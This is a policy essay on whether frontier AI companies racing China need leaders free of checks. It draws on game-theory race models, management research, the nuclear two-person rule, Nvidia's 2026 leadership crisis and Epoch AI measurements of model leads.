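Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this point for states. They assume for the sake of argument that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are true, and ask what follows. The most important assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

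They argue that the advantage has to arrive suddenly to be decisive. If AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up, or interfere before it was too late. But a sudden leap would be dangerous for the state that made it. Rivals who saw it coming might attack American data centers instead of waiting for defeat, and engineers would have little time to learn how to control the system.

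Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could lose its democracy even if it avoided a war and kept control of the system. A small group would direct the superintelligence, perhaps one company, the head of a government project, or part of the security establishment. A system able to defeat foreign armies would also give that group a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup much more likely. Americans would then have to rely on the group's goodwill, and a race entered to avoid living under an authoritarian government might have created one at home.

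This argument assumes that an AI system that gives a state overwhelming power would also give its builders overwhelming power. That seems plausible, although it wasn't true of the atomic bomb. The United States alone had atomic bombs in 1945, and nobody who ran the Manhattan Project took over the country. A bomb is of little use to somebody who wants to rule a city rather than destroy it, and the bomb's builders still needed soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers. An AI system that can hack, persuade people and direct drones would be far more useful at home and could replace many of those helpers. How dangerous this is depends on how many people share control of the system.

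Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence at all, and don't recommend second signatures or stronger boards. Someone who thinks the race will happen anyway can use their point about concentrated power to argue for checks on whoever runs the winning project. Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But they doubt that anyone could work out how to build such a system during a race, which leaves little time and encourages secrecy.

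The race side's best answer is that a rival state's victory would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical version of this answer themselves. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence that it builds, which leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it would consider equally catastrophic. A government that cares above all about its country's survival will choose the 10% risk.

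This calculation leaves out the danger of a coup at home. If we add an invented 12% chance that the people who run the American project seize power, and count that as equally bad, going ahead carries a 22% risk of disaster, which is worse than holding back. If checks on those people halve the chance of a coup to 6%, the total falls to 16%, and going ahead is again the safer choice. In this example, the case for the United States racing depends on the checks.

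A defender of the race argument may reject the assumption that all these outcomes are equally bad. An American who seized power would rule people who are used to voting and suing, and might leave some of their institutions alone. The Chinese government has long experience of censorship and one-party rule. These are reasons to prefer the American, but with the first set of figures, losing the race has to be more than twice as bad as misuse before the check is no longer worth having. Someone in Brazil or India might also see little difference between the two outcomes, because an American leader with a decisive advantage over every army would not have to stop at the border.

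Another answer is that China will race whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They contrast it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 0 to that state and 2 to the one that holds back. These last two numbers are probably swapped, since they would make restraint the better choice in every case.

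With the two numbers swapped, each state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. (If that chance is *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*.) This fits their claim that states wouldn't need perfect proof of each other's restraint. But the result depends on the payoffs. A state that thought racing alone was worth 12 would race whatever it expected the other to do.

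Checks on company leaders could help here too. Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowers and outside auditors among the ways to verify an agreement. A leader not subject to outside audits could tell Beijing that the company had stopped a project, but would struggle to prove it.

### Freedom and rules in emergencies

American lawyers argued about unchecked presidential power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Posner and Vermeule (2003) distinguish two views in *Accommodating Emergencies*. The "accommodation" view is that the government should relax or suspend the constitution during an emergency. The "strict" view, which they criticize, is that constitutional rules should apply as usual.

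Posner and Vermeule's main argument is that judicial review helps only if the government tends to choose badly and judges can improve on its choices, according to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) on their later work. They think few areas meet both conditions. They also describe a frontier along which a government can gain security only by giving up some liberty.

This seems to be the best defense of the race side's instincts, although it concerns governments and terrorism. Applied to an AI company, it implies that directors who understand the models less well than the chief executive should overrule the chief executive only where they are likely to do better. That is a reasonable objection to a board that wants to redesign training runs, but a weaker one to a second approver. The approver doesn't need to understand the research better than the leader does to notice that the leader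 has no legitimate reason to open a guardrail-free model alone at night.

The trade-off between speed and protection supports the race argument less than it might seem to. A company has to choose between the two only if it has already adopted every check that barely slows it down. Until then, it can add protection with almost no loss of speed.

Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, add that emergency policies are often better than ordinary ones. Emergencies can break up an unjust status quo and make people think about the common good. The Civil War led to the end of slavery, and the Depression to social security. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to expect politicians to be more cynical in an emergency than at other times.

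Two parts of this don't carry over to AI companies. Posner and Vermeule expect people to follow public affairs more closely in an emergency, which limits political trickery, but the public can't follow what an executive does with an unreleased model. The reply about high stakes also doesn't depend on powerful AI making leaders more cynical. Leaders who are no more ambitious than before could still become more dangerous, because AI would let them do more.

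*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) argues against the belief that speed requires freedom from rules. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, begins with his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from her file, then they swapped and read both again. They knew that delay could kill her, but they took the time to check because the wrong blood could kill her too.

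In Holmes's view, urgency is a reason to have rules. People under pressure freeze, panic, or fix on one danger and miss another. A rule they have practiced saves them from thinking everything through on the spot and lets a team work together without discussion. Holmes cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where one kind of infection fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist. He also reports that a federal office then banned the checklist because nobody had obtained informed consent for it. A defender of the race argument could cite the ban as a case of a bad rule blocking a good one.

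Holmes expects the objection that nurses see the same problems every day, whereas a new kind of threat has no tested procedure. The objection also applies to AI, since nobody has practiced managing a superintelligence. He answers that people have the same weaknesses even when the threat is new. He also separates novelty from urgency. A house fire is urgent but familiar. The threat of nuclear terrorism was new, but it would last for decades, which left plenty of time to consult. For slower crises he recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He thinks secrecy and speed may be worth their drawbacks when a government is carrying out a policy, but probably not when it is making one.

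Most of the AI race looks more like the slow kind of crisis. A company plans a training run over weeks, and directors have time to ask questions during a race that lasts for years. If AI began to improve itself within days, some decisions would become urgent in the way that emergency-room decisions are. By Holmes's reasoning, the company would then need rules it had already agreed on and rehearsed. For example, it might decide in advance which test results would stop a run and who could restart it.

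His argument is limited because most of his rules protect against honest mistakes by people who have no reason to resist the rules, such as a nurse asked to read a label twice. A leader who wants to misuse a model has a reason to skip the procedure, so a company also needs somebody who can refuse to go on without it, just as the blood check depends partly on having a second nurse.

### Two people for the weapon, one for the order

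The United States has faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons, and it checks the military personnel who handle them more tightly than the president. Under the military's two-person rule, anyone with a nuclear weapon must be accompanied by another qualified person, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch center, two officers have to act together to launch a missile. The president, however, can order a launch alone, and neither Congress nor the secretary of defense can veto it.

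The military's rule that no one may handle a nuclear weapon alone supports this reply. No technology has had higher stakes or, in a crisis, less time to spare, yet the military keeps the rule. This works because the check is quick and crews practice it. The closest equivalent at an AI company is requiring multi-party approval for a model without guardrails.

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch supports the race argument. A missile from Russia could land within about half an hour, and a president who had to persuade a committee might lose part of the American arsenal before it voted. The two-person rule also binds only the president's subordinates, so it is no precedent for requiring a chief executive to get a second signature.

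But the president can lose the job, unlike a founder with a majority of the votes, and the officers who receive the order may refuse it if it is illegal, which obedient AI systems would not do. The missile's flight time also justifies sole authority only when an attack is already on its way. A president who wants to strike first usually has time to ask for approval, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before such a strike. A chief executive who wants to open a guardrail-free model, or start a training run that will last for weeks, can nearly always wait longer than half an hour.

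## Whether companies do better under leaders with few checks

The race argument depends on the freedom premise, that a leader's freedom makes a company fast. Researchers can test this more easily than the fear of a coup, because companies in other industries have long differed in how much power their chief executives hold. But the studies mostly compare companies where one person makes the big decisions with companies where several people take part. That is not quite the same as comparing leaders with and without checks, because a board may still be able to dismiss a chief executive who decides everything alone.

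Speed is also only part of success. A company might decide quickly but badly, or it might have more triumphs and more disasters than its rivals but do no better on average.

### Fast decisions at computer companies

Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) studied eight small microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had entered the market and the technology was changing quickly. Her team interviewed the top managers at each company and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or change strategy. Four of the companies made these decisions in four months or less, while the other four took six to 18 months.

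Some management researchers had recommended that leaders decide alone when speed is essential. Eisenhardt found no pattern connecting speed with concentrated power, writing that "some autocrats were fast, but others were slow."

One of the slow autocrats ran a company called Alpha (all the names are invented). He worked alone on a plan for a new product for most of a year, and his whole team opposed it when he presented it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he thought of a different product and imposed it without consulting anyone. The final choice was quick, but reaching it had taken a year. Managers at another company, Presidential, decided everything by consensus, which one of them said gave everyone a veto. They took 18 months to decide whether to develop one product.

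At all four fast companies, the top managers tried to agree when they had a dispute, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible. The chief executives also took advice from one or two experienced colleagues, compared several options at once and closely followed current figures on sales, cash and engineering. The head of the company called Zap said it had "very strong controls", by which he meant constant measurement of the business, not limits on himself.

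Supporters of the race argument can cite the story of Presidential, whose managers badly needed someone who could settle their disputes. But like Hamilton's case for a single executive, the story is an argument against leadership by committee, not against a board that can dismiss the chief executive.

At Omicron, one of the slow companies, the board sped up a decision. The managers had spent about a year deciding whether to change strategy and then months more on what the new strategy should be. When the directors pressed them for an answer, the chief executive soon chose a recent idea that he had never discussed inside the company, so the pressure may have made the decision worse as well as faster. Omicron later hired a new chief executive, and its sales rose by 50%. At Triumph, one of the fast companies, a newly arrived chief executive set a new strategy within six weeks. Changing the leader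 can therefore make a company faster, but only if the old leader leaves willingly or somebody has the power to remove them.

Internal politics may explain why the autocrats weren't reliably faster. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988), also a study of eight microcomputer companies, found that autocratic chief executives maneuvered covertly and provoked their subordinates into doing the same. Such maneuvering takes time and tends to keep information from the person deciding.

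The study covered eight companies with between 50 and 500 employees, so its results don't establish how to run a company as large as Google. It does show that concentrated power isn't enough to make a company fast, and that some companies are fast without a leader who ignores everyone else.

### Growth and profit

Eisenhardt's fast companies also did better than her slow ones. Sales at Zap, a fast company, grew 25% to 100% a quarter. Among the slow companies, Neutron went bankrupt and Presidential's sales fell 30%. She calls this evidence tenuous, because a company's results depend on many other things. She also warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors.

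Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, tested the connection on a much larger sample of 318 chief executives. Using data collected between 1996 and 2000, they found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. In their statistical model, decision speed also accounted for part of the relationship between centralization and performance.

In the management research, this is probably the best evidence for the freedom premise, because it fits the idea that companies gain from having a few people make the decisions. But centralization describes how a company divides decisions among its managers. A company could log its chief executive's requests to a model, or give its board the power to dismiss the chief executive, and remain just as centralized.

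Decision speed also depends on the leader's character. Wally and Baum (1994), in *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, studied 151 companies and found faster decisions where the chief executive had more cognitive ability, relied more on intuition, tolerated more risk and was readier to act. The study doesn't show that oversight makes bold leaders timid, as a defender of the race argument might worry. A board that wants a fast company could also look for these traits when it hires a chief executive.

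Supervision from above can even help managers decide faster. In a company that owns several businesses, headquarters supervises the managers who run each one. *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making* examined five such international companies and identified six types of control. Setting goals, rewarding results and controlling how managers made decisions led to faster decisions, while two other types made no difference. The finding about process is the most useful here because it suggests that a rule about how to decide can save time. The comparison with an AI company's board is loose, though, because outside directors, unlike headquarters staff, don't work on the business full time.

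Formal planning doesn't seem to stop companies from growing either. Yang and co-authors surveyed 262 chief executives who had studied at Harvard Business School. Some used highly structured processes to make strategy, while others relied heavily on instinct. Companies with more structured processes tended to be larger and to have faster employment growth. Size and growth could be the cause rather than the result, because a large, growing company may need more procedure.

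Shepherd (2020) notes that relatively few researchers have studied the speed of strategic decisions and that their results conflict. He considers whether speed helps or harms the quality of a decision an open question. A defender of the race argument can cite Baum and Wally for the claim that companies that decide quickly tend to do well, but has much less support for the claim that a leader must be unchecked to decide quickly.

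### Triumphs and disasters

Concentrated power may affect how widely a company's results vary, even if it doesn't change the average. Economists reasoned that because managers make mistakes, results should vary more when fewer managers take part in the top decisions. They estimated how many took part from facts such as whether someone other than the chief executive chaired the board. Stock returns, profits relative to assets and market valuations all varied significantly more at companies where fewer people made the decisions.

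An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can mostly ignore variation in how they perform, because the good surprises make up for the bad ones. In a race among five companies, that variation can decide who wins.

A research gamble might be equally likely to put a company three months ahead of where it would have been or three months behind, so that on average the company gains nothing. But a company two months behind the leading company would have an even chance of taking the lead if it gambled, where it would otherwise have none. The leading company has the opposite incentive, since the gamble would put a safe lead at risk. Freedom to take big risks is therefore more useful to the leader of a company that is behind.

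The American lead over China depends mostly on the best American company. If all five companies took this gamble independently, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them gained three months, so the country could benefit from bold leaders even if the average company gained nothing. This is a good argument for the race side, and better than the claim that unchecked leaders usually make better decisions.

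But it assumes that a company that fails harms only itself. That is true of a company that wastes three months on a bad design, but not of one that releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Success at the other four companies wouldn't make up for that. If each of the five companies had a 2% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. Because the country's capability depends on its most successful company and its safety on its most reckless, it would gain most from checks that prevent disasters without discouraging risky research.

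Evidence on boards gives some hope that this is possible. Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) used changes in American rules to study companies that moved to independent boards. These companies then obtained more patents, and other inventors cited their patents more often, but they concentrated on more familiar and crowded areas of technology. Most of the extra citations went to patents of middling importance. The numbers of highly cited and uncited patents didn't change significantly.

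Independent boards didn't seem to reduce the number of breakthroughs these companies made. But the move towards familiar areas gives some support to the fear that oversight makes companies cautious, and it would worry an AI company that needed a new idea to catch up. Patents are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster, because a company could invent a lot and still release something dangerous.

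### The AI companies' records

Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI, now part of SpaceX, are the two leaders of frontier AI companies whom nobody can outvote. In 2025 and 2026, the models with the best results on general capability tests mostly came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI was sometimes close to the front, while Meta trailed for much of that time. If a leader's freedom were a very large advantage, Meta and xAI should have been ahead.

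This is only weak evidence against a strong version of the freedom premise, because there are just five companies. If checks made no difference and the order were random, Meta and xAI would still take the last two places one time in ten.

The result also depends on how one classifies the companies. If Google counts as founder-controlled, although its founders no longer run it, the founder-controlled group includes one of the industry's strongest companies. OpenAI is hard to classify too, because someone who thinks its directors would never dare dismiss Altman again might count him as a leader with few checks.

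The companies also started with very different resources. Google had been doing AI research for many years before the current race and designs its own chips. Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI was already eight years old, and within about two years xAI had models that could compete with the best. A defender of the race argument can fairly point out that xAI caught up so quickly under a leader who needed nobody's permission. But Musk also brought a fortune and a reputation that attracts engineers, and nobody can tell how much of the speed came from his freedom to act, his money or his reputation.

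People also remember founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk because their companies survived. A fair comparison would include founders who had just as much control but whose companies failed after a bad bet, before they could train a large model.

Comparing the same company before and after a change in oversight can be a better test, because much else about it stays the same. OpenAI stayed near the front of the industry, with no obvious lasting damage, after its board dismissed Altman and then took him back. But he was gone too briefly to show much about how OpenAI would have done without him. Meta could soon provide better evidence. If its independent directors begin reviewing releases, as Zuckerberg promised, researchers could compare how long Meta takes to release models before and after the change, with the same founder in charge.

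### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Another defense of unconstrained leaders is that a leader may be too valuable for a company to risk losing. Nvidia, which designs the chips most frontier AI companies use to train their models, had to consider this in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had led the company since he helped found it in 1993.

Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Huang didn't control the votes. He held only 3.6% of the shares, according to *The Spy Scandal That Lays Bare Nvidia's Governance Vacuum*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His directors could have dismissed him, but they were badly placed to supervise him. The board had no chair, which is true of only about 1% of companies in a broad index of American stocks, and the company had no succession plan. Huang and the lead director together set the agenda for board meetings and decided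 what information directors received. Three of the ten independent directors had served for at least 25 years. Long success and a respectful board can evidently let a leader avoid close supervision, even without special shares.

Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on 12 November. The board said he had disclosed personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to NDTV Profit's *Will Jensen Huang Return To Nvidia As CEO?* News reports alleged that he'd had a relationship with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation about her. Huang later acknowledged the relationship but told senators in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information.

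The timing of the board's knowledge matters most for oversight, because directors can't assess a security risk until someone tells them about it. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators he had not volunteered the relationship to the board.

The board named board member Harvey Jones as its first chair and made chief financial officer Colette Kress interim chief executive. On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. He said the board wanted a permanent successor as quickly as possible but wouldn't hurry the choice, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. Scripps News' *Nvidia's board rules out Huang's return, as chipmaker posts blowout quarter* reported that the board also announced a new committee to oversee national security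 and export controls.

By then the directors were under heavy pressure to take him back. Huang had said that morning that he would return if they asked. A petition for his return had nearly 200,000 names (Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia hold first earnings call since former CEO's departure*). On 22 November President Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang because it would be best for the company and for the United States (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The next day, 11 days after Huang resigned, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candor. It also said they had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

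Trump wrote that America needed Huang at Nvidia to ensure the success of the company and of the American economy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top at AI behemoth Nvidia* reports that he also worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang and that the United States would then fall behind in the race. Trump may also have had a personal interest, since his disclosures showed that he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio and that he can't influence their decisions.

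The fear that China would hire Huang is a kind of race argument, but it is about keeping a talented person at an American company rather than about speed. In his public reasons, Trump didn't argue that Nvidia would move too slowly if a board could overrule Huang. He even urged the company to keep investigating whether it had obeyed American export controls.

Huang returned to a company with more formal checks than before. Jones stayed on as chair, the export committee remained, and a separate committee of independent directors continued to investigate whether foreign intelligence had targeted Huang. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer.

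It is less clear whether the directors could now refuse Huang anything important. A columnist in Mint wrote that they had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's directors did after dismissing Altman. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) quotes Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins, calling it "crazy" to give in to such pressure. She thought shareholders should demand a new board. Nvidia's directors had the legal power to keep Huang out and had announced they would use it. They now know that the president, many employees and much of the technology industry may take his side in the next dispute.

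### How much a company loses without its leader

Investors clearly valued Huang's return highly. Nolan reports that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% at midday on 23 November. A defender of the race argument can reasonably take this as a sign that one person matters a great deal, even at a company with thousands of skilled engineers.

But a share price reflects what investors expect, and investors could have wanted Huang back for several reasons. His return ended the uncertainty about who would run the company and restored a chief executive with unusual influence in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia says it won't bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he had used his relationship with Trump to overturn a ban on some chip exports to China. If investors were paying for that influence, the jump in the share price doesn't show that he makes better or faster decisions about chips.

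Eleven days are too short to measure how the company performed without Huang. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion while he was away, about twice as much as a year earlier, but it had earned this before he resigned. Kress also raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. That suggests the interim leadership didn't expect an immediate collapse, but it was only a forecast, based largely on work done under Huang. Ruwitch cites an analyst who thought any effect of new leadership would take months to appear in the numbers.

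Research on chief executives who suddenly become unavailable gives better evidence of how much leaders matter. Resignations are hard to learn from, because companies often change leaders when something else has already gone wrong. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided much of this problem in *Do CEOs Matter?* by studying Danish chief executives who went into hospital. They found that a leader's absence significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people. When other senior managers went into hospital, their companies' performance didn't suffer in the same way.

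This supports the claim that leaders matter, and frontier AI companies are growing and depend heavily on skilled people. But the companies in the study lost their leader for a time, a much larger disruption than requiring the leader to get a second signature. Most Danish companies are also far smaller than Nvidia or Google and have fewer people who could step in.

A company can make itself needlessly dependent on its leader. At Nvidia, more than 60 people reported directly to Huang, and he had no obvious deputy. His departure would probably have been less of a risk if the company had had a succession plan and a deputy whom investors knew. Boards are normally responsible for preparing a successor, so some of the apparent evidence that a leader is indispensable may be a result of weak oversight in the past.

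Weak oversight might also have hurt the United States in its race with China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably kept the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the company's pattern of disregard for national security had endangered America's lead in AI. These are accusations by politicians, and the investigations are still open. Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. If better controls had kept some of those chips out of China, they would have helped the United States in the race, even if they had slowed some of Nvidia's sales.

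Even the strongest claim that a leader is indispensable is only a reason not to dismiss them. It doesn't count against a board chair, an export committee or a log unless the leader would rather leave than accept them. Musk threatened to leave when he wanted more of Tesla's votes, but Huang came back with the new committees in place. A company that can't do without its leader may need such checks more, because its directors can't credibly threaten to dismiss that person once something has gone wrong. The directors need to hear about problems early, from people who don't depend on the leader. Nvidia's new compliance officer, for example, will report to a committee of the board.

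## What a short delay costs against rival companies and China

A month's delay matters more to a company that is a week ahead of its rivals than to a country that is seven months ahead. Researchers now measure both kinds of lead, but not very precisely.

### How long an AI company stays first

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after it came out in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and none kept it for 100 days. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

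A company can stay first for longer than any one of its models, because the next model to take the lead may also be its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company was first for more than six months.

Some leads are also very small. In Epoch AI's June 2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was second with 161.0, although the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap between the two companies equaled about eight days of progress.

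The race argument is right that a company can lose first place by delaying a week or two. But such a delay would set the United States back very little. If OpenAI had vanished in June 2026, the best American score would have dropped by only 0.3 points, because Anthropic was close behind.

Epoch describes the rise since 2024 as linear, so a month's delay meant losing about as many points in 2026 as in 2025. Self-improving AI could still make lost weeks matter more, as the race side argues.

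### How far behind China is

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Another Epoch AI analysis covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. Between January and May 2026, open models were four months behind the best closed models on average, or six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than an older closed model. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and American companies don't always release their strongest models.

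Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but on the tests DeepSeek reported, the model looked only about two months behind. An average over many easy tests can make the gap look very small, because both models score near the top. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software test they scored 44% and 78%, and on a set of hacking problems about 32% and 71%. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models.

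The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. But a joint British and American government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

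The gap seems to have grown since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that difference comes from a recent change in the index's method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

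All these lags are also rough because companies release models weeks or months apart, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* If a Chinese model scores between two American models released ten weeks apart, the estimated lag can change by up to ten weeks depending on which one the researcher compares it with.

In the earlier invented examples, a board's reviews of training runs caused four days of delay a year if they started early and 20 if they started late. Both delays are shorter than a typical stay at the top, if that is seven weeks, and the lead over China, if that is seven months.

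| Delay | Points on Epoch's index | Share of a median stay at the top | Share of the lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.15 | 8% | 2% |
| 20 days | 0.8 | 41% | 9% |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 61% | 14% |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 122% | 28% |

Delays that recur every year add up. After three years, a company that loses 20 days a year will be 60 days behind where it would have been, which is longer than most models stay first. If every American company lost 20 days a year and Chinese companies lost none, China would still need more than ten years to close a seven-month gap.

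David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, is the government official most associated with the opposite view. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That is a fair objection to a rule that delays every company by a month each year, but a weak one to a check that delays a single company by four days.

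### Delays that slow China too

These calculations assume that China advances at the same speed whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. Chinese companies save time by following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data much more cheaply.

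ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

If this is right, the effect of a check depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies finish their models on time but hold them back for six months before release. Chinese companies then have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, and the real gap may hardly change. Limits on training, such as a cap on computing power, use up part of the lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would use up all of it. So a board that blocks a release may lose its company many customers while barely weakening the American position against China. If the company is ahead of its American rivals, stopping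 a training run weakens that position more.

ChinaTalk concedes that the estimate rests on little evidence. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early signs suggest its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defenses hold, Chinese companies will learn less from each American release, so delaying one will slow them less. But the American lead will also be longer, which leaves more time for checks. ChinaTalk doubts that the defenses will work fully for coding, since anyone who uses a model to write software can see which steps it takes.

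### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how companies will behave when a rival is close, which measured leads don't show. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

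A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all of them choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

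- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It therefore loses ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if skill matters twice as much relative to cutting corners (μ = 2), two teams have nothing to gain from taking risks, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Halving enmity at μ = 1 has the same effect.

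The result about enmity complicates the race argument, because the more a leader fears a rival's victory, the more safety that leader will give up to prevent it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". In the model, teams that think this way take the largest risks. An American company that would be fairly content to lose to another American company has much less reason to take such risks.

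The formula's number of teams is harder to apply to the real race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The formula would give a very high risk if all of them had a real chance of winning, but most of the Chinese companies are months behind.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding concerns information. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anything about capabilities. It rises to 33% if each team knows its own capability, because a weak team knows that it can win only by gambling. If everybody knows everybody's capability, it is 42%. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and it takes very few if its rival is close. (When enmity is low and skill matters little, full knowledge can be safer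 than knowing only one's own capability.)

AI companies can test one another's released models and read public rankings, so they are probably closest to the case of full knowledge. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep a company's unreleased results from its rivals.

### A check as a small handicap

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss checks on leaders, but their equations are easy to extend to them. Suppose companies A and B race with full enmity and μ = 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's, but each knows which rules bind the other. A check then lowers A's score by 0.1. If the whole range of capability equals ten months of work, A loses one month.

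The result depends on whether A gets any safety in return for its lost time, and on how B responds:

| Check | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
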